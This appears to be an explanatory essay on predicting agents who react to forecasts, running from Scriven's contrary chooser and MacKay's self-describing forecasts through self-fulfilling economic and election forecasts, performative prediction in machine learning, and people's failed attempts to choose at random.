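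To predict Nora, the forecaster must work out what her calculation will lead her to do, but her calculation is about his. If reproducing a calculation always takes a little longer than the calculation itself, he needs more time than she uses, and she needs more time than he uses, so they can't both finish.

Lewis and Richardson accept two weaker claims. For any given chooser, there could be a forecaster with enough computing power to predict her, and for any given forecaster, there could be a chooser he couldn't predict. Neither claim implies Scriven's conclusion that there could be a chooser whom no forecaster could predict. Giving the chooser unlimited time doesn't fix the argument, because a forecaster could have unlimited time too, and then neither would ever stop calculating.

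This reply seems right, and it makes Scriven's result much less important for ordinary people. A customer who wants to prove a large company's forecasts wrong usually has far less computing power than the company and doesn't know what data it holds. She can reliably do so only if somebody tells her the forecast.

### Forecasts the subject shouldn't believe

In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), the neuroscientist Donald MacKay considers what a perfect forecast would mean for the person it is about. He imagines a scientist who knows everything happening in a man's brain and writes a description of it for the man to read. If the description is about the man's breathing, the scientist can allow for the effect of reading it. But if it covers the part of the brain that will take in the description, believing it would change that part and make the description out of date.

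MacKay concluded that such a description may be valid for the scientist, as long as he keeps it to himself. But it is not "the truth", because anybody would be right to believe the truth, and the man described would be wrong to believe this description. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), MacKay contrasted this with the dates of future eclipses, which anyone who accepts the astronomers' data and theory has to accept.

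Major C. W. Hume, a member of MacKay's audience, objected that the scientist could mislead the man. Suppose the scientist calculates that if he tells a man he will choose porridge, the man will choose prunes "out of cussedness". The scientist can then write down "prunes" and say "porridge". MacKay replied that the scientist can't claim the man ought to believe what he is told, and that the written forecast would stop being valid if the man saw it.

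A written forecast can still come true even if the person it describes couldn't hear and believe it without making it false. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2010) reject MacKay's idea of truth because it makes the truth of a forecast depend on whether the person hears and believes it. For example, "You haven't noticed the spider on your sleeve" is true until someone tells you about the spider.

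Only MacKay's point about deciding still holds. The scientist can't show the man the forecast and correctly tell him that he has nothing left to decide, because the man's reaction to the forecast helps determine what he does.

### Why this doesn't refute determinism

Scriven thought his argument showed that determinism, if true, doesn't make everything predictable. Rummens and Cuypers agree only in part, and they use a simpler case to explain why. One machine must print 0 or 1 at a fixed time. A second machine reads the printout and then outputs the other number. If P is the prediction and A is the second machine's action, the prediction is right only if P = A. But the second machine ensures that A = not-P, so the forecaster would have to solve

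P = not-P,

which has no solution. Any programmer could build the second machine, so the result has nothing to do with free will or with anything special about human beings.

Everything in this example can still be determined. If the first machine is built to print 0 when it can't find an answer, it will print 0 and the second machine will output 1. An observer outside the system, like Laplace's intellect, could predict both numbers because nothing in the system reacts to that observer. The laws and starting conditions fix P and A, but requiring the two to be equal is an extra condition that may not hold.

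Rummens and Cuypers also think Lewis and Richardson were wrong to make the puzzle depend on how fast the machines calculate, because the second machine has time to react once the first has printed its number. Their objection holds if the second machine can read the printout. If it has to work out the number itself, as in Scriven's version, speed matters.

This kind of unpredictability doesn't make anyone free, since the second machine has it and isn't free. People can also be predictable and still choose freely. If everybody expects a man to help his neighbour fix a shed, and he helps because he sees no reason not to, he has still chosen to help.

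### Forecasts that come true after publication

Most people react to forecasts much less strongly than Nora. The economist Oskar Morgenstern nevertheless argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasts were impossible, since any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can still be accurate when people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, and Simon studied election polls that make voters join the leading side or rally to the trailing one.

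Their result mainly requires that people's reaction to the forecast be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. If the reaction is continuous and forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, at least one possible forecast would come true if published.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a drawing to explain why a forecast can be correct even when it affects the outcome. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, and the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve showing how outcomes depend on forecasts starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the curve is unbroken, it must touch the diagonal, and at that point the outcome equals the forecast.

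Suppose a clinic tells a patient the probability p that he will miss his next appointment. The higher the number, the harder he tries to come, so that the true probability becomes 0.8 − 0.4p. If the clinic announces 0.8, the true probability falls to 0.48. If it announces 0.4, the true probability is 0.64. The correct announcement solves

p = 0.8 − 0.4p, so 1.4p = 0.8 and p ≈ 0.57.

After hearing 0.57, the patient has a 57% chance of missing the appointment. The clinic has taken his reaction into account in advance.

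A clinic that didn't know the formula could find this number by trial and error, using many similar patients. It could announce 0.8, see that 48% stay away, announce 0.48 next time, and so on. The results would be 0.48, 0.61, 0.56 and 0.58, with each error 0.4 times the size of the last and in the opposite direction. If patients reacted so strongly that the true probability was 1 − p, a clinic that started at 0.8 would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, although 0.5 would be correct.

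### Where it fails

The result doesn't help with a yes/no forecast about Nora, because the forecaster can announce only 0 or 1, and she does the opposite of whichever is announced. If the forecaster may announce a probability, and she responds to "you will order tea with probability p" by ordering it with probability 1 − p, then a forecast of 0.5 is correct.

Scriven thought that a contrary person could defeat probabilistic forecasts just as easily as definite ones. If the forecaster says that she will order tea r% of the time, she can order it (100 − r)% of the time. But this rule fails at r = 50, where she does exactly what he predicted. To defeat every forecast, her behavior has to change abruptly at some point as the forecast varies. For example, she could follow the rule for every other forecast but order tea 80% of the time when the forecast is 50%.

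A group's response to a forecast can change gradually even if each member's response changes abruptly. Suppose 1,000 people read a forecast of how many of them will go to the beach, and each goes unless the forecast exceeds a personal limit. If their limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, about 700 people go when the forecast is 300, and about 500 go when it is 500. Each person's decision changes at a single point, but those points differ, so attendance falls gradually as the forecast rises. This is why the result applies better to shares of a population than to single decisions.

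Group reactions can jump too, as in an election example from Scriven. Suppose a candidate would normally get 52% of the vote, but if a published forecast puts her above 50%, some of her supporters switch sides and she gets 47%. Any forecast above 50% is then too high and any other forecast is too low, so no published forecast is correct. If few enough supporters switched that she still got 51%, a forecast of 51% would be correct.

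Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this requires knowing how people react to the forecast, including how much they believe it. If the patient takes the clinic's number only half as seriously as the clinic assumes, the true probability is 0.8 − 0.2p. Announcing 0.57 then leads to a true probability of 0.69, and the correct announcement would have been 0.67. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

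Palacio-Vera also separates "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding traffic jams are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In a group of trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even when the forecaster couldn't have made a correct private one. For example, a bank will probably fail if everyone believes an announcement that it will, and it may survive if everyone believes an announcement that it is safe. In both cases, the forecast comes true largely because people follow it.

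### Machine learning with reactions

Since 2020 computer scientists have studied this problem under the name *performative prediction*. Older work was mostly about a single public forecast, such as a price or an election result, while the newer work is about models that make a separate prediction for each person, which can affect that person's behaviour. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of loan applicants who change their finances to get a better credit score. As a result, the score stops working.

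Companies usually deal with changing behaviour by retraining their models on new data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a theorem that, under certain technical conditions on how the model's error is measured, repeated retraining reaches a stable model if people react weakly enough to its predictions. The clinic's trial and error worked for the same reason.

A stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces. Another model might still predict better, because it might lead people to behave in ways that are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a company collects never contradict the model. They also distinguish between predicting well by learning what people will do and predicting well by steering people towards the prediction.

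*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) goes further than the 1954 result. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find forecasts that are right on average, even if a small change in the forecast can cause a large change in how people react. Finding them is usually about as easy as if nobody reacted. The forecasts may be partly random. In the election example, a pollster could publish 50% with probability 0.6 and 50.1% with probability 0.4. Over many such elections, the candidate would get 52% six times in ten and 47% otherwise, an average of 50%, although each forecast would miss by two or three points.

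Perdomo also shows that forecasts can be right on average and still useless. Suppose students believe whatever they hear about their chances, so that a student told "you have a probability p of passing" passes with exactly that probability. If a school tells everyone 0.5, the forecast is accurate as a probability, but it doesn't distinguish those who pass from those who fail, and its average squared error is 0.25. Telling everyone 1 makes them all pass and telling everyone 0 makes them all fail, so both forecasts have an error of 0, and the school can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

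In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how much an app's developers can learn from existing users about people who might join later, when both groups react to the app's predictions. In the worst case, existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them false. The predictions would then look accurate in the app's own data but fail for new users. The researchers also find that the more a model changes people's behaviour, the less its developers can learn from the resulting data.

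*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) is about intervening to detect when predictions affect outcomes. It treats the probability of an outcome, such as an applicant becoming insolvent, as depending on both the person's records and the prediction. Two applicants with identical records could then have different chances of insolvency because a lender made different predictions about them. Past records alone may not reveal this, since the lender never sees what would have happened after a different prediction.

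These are mostly mathematical results about assumed reactions. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly people react in practice, which probably varies a lot. For example, someone told that he will be at home at 3 a.m. is unlikely to go out just to defy the prediction.

### Trying to be random

A person who doesn't know the forecast can still try to defeat it by choosing at random. If she picks among n options with equal probability, any forecaster will be right 1/n of the time. Scriven thought people could easily do this by inventing a mental procedure "no more predictable than a roulette wheel".

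Psychologists and economists have tested this with a game called matching pennies. Two players choose heads or tails at the same time. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. An opponent can exploit a player who leans towards heads, so the only safe strategy is to play each side half the time, with no pattern from one round to the next. In experiments, people often come close to half and half overall but leave patterns in the order of their choices. Most commonly, they switch sides too often, because long runs of the same side don't look random to them.

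A fair coin repeats its last result half the time. If a player switches 60% of the time, guessing the opposite of her last choice will be right 60% of the time, even if she plays heads and tails equally often. Switching too often is only part of the pattern in the coin flips people make up, since even the best model that Fudenberg and colleagues tested missed most of the regularity.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote a program that exploits such patterns without any theory of them. A person repeatedly presses one of two keys, trying to be random, and the program guesses each key in advance. It counts which key this person has pressed after each short sequence of keys, then guesses the one that has been more common after the latest sequence. Aaronson has put its success rate at about 70%, but this figure comes from an informal classroom demonstration, so it is only a rough guide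 to how well the program would do with other people. A program guessing at random would get at least 70 keys right in only about one of every 25,000 runs of 100 keys, so luck would be a poor explanation for such a result.

The program has this advantage only because it hides its guess until the person has pressed a key. If it showed the guess first, anyone could beat it every time by pressing the other key. When the guess is hidden, the person's best defence is to flip a coin before each press and type the result instead of relying on their own sense of what looks random. The program will then guess correctly about half the time.
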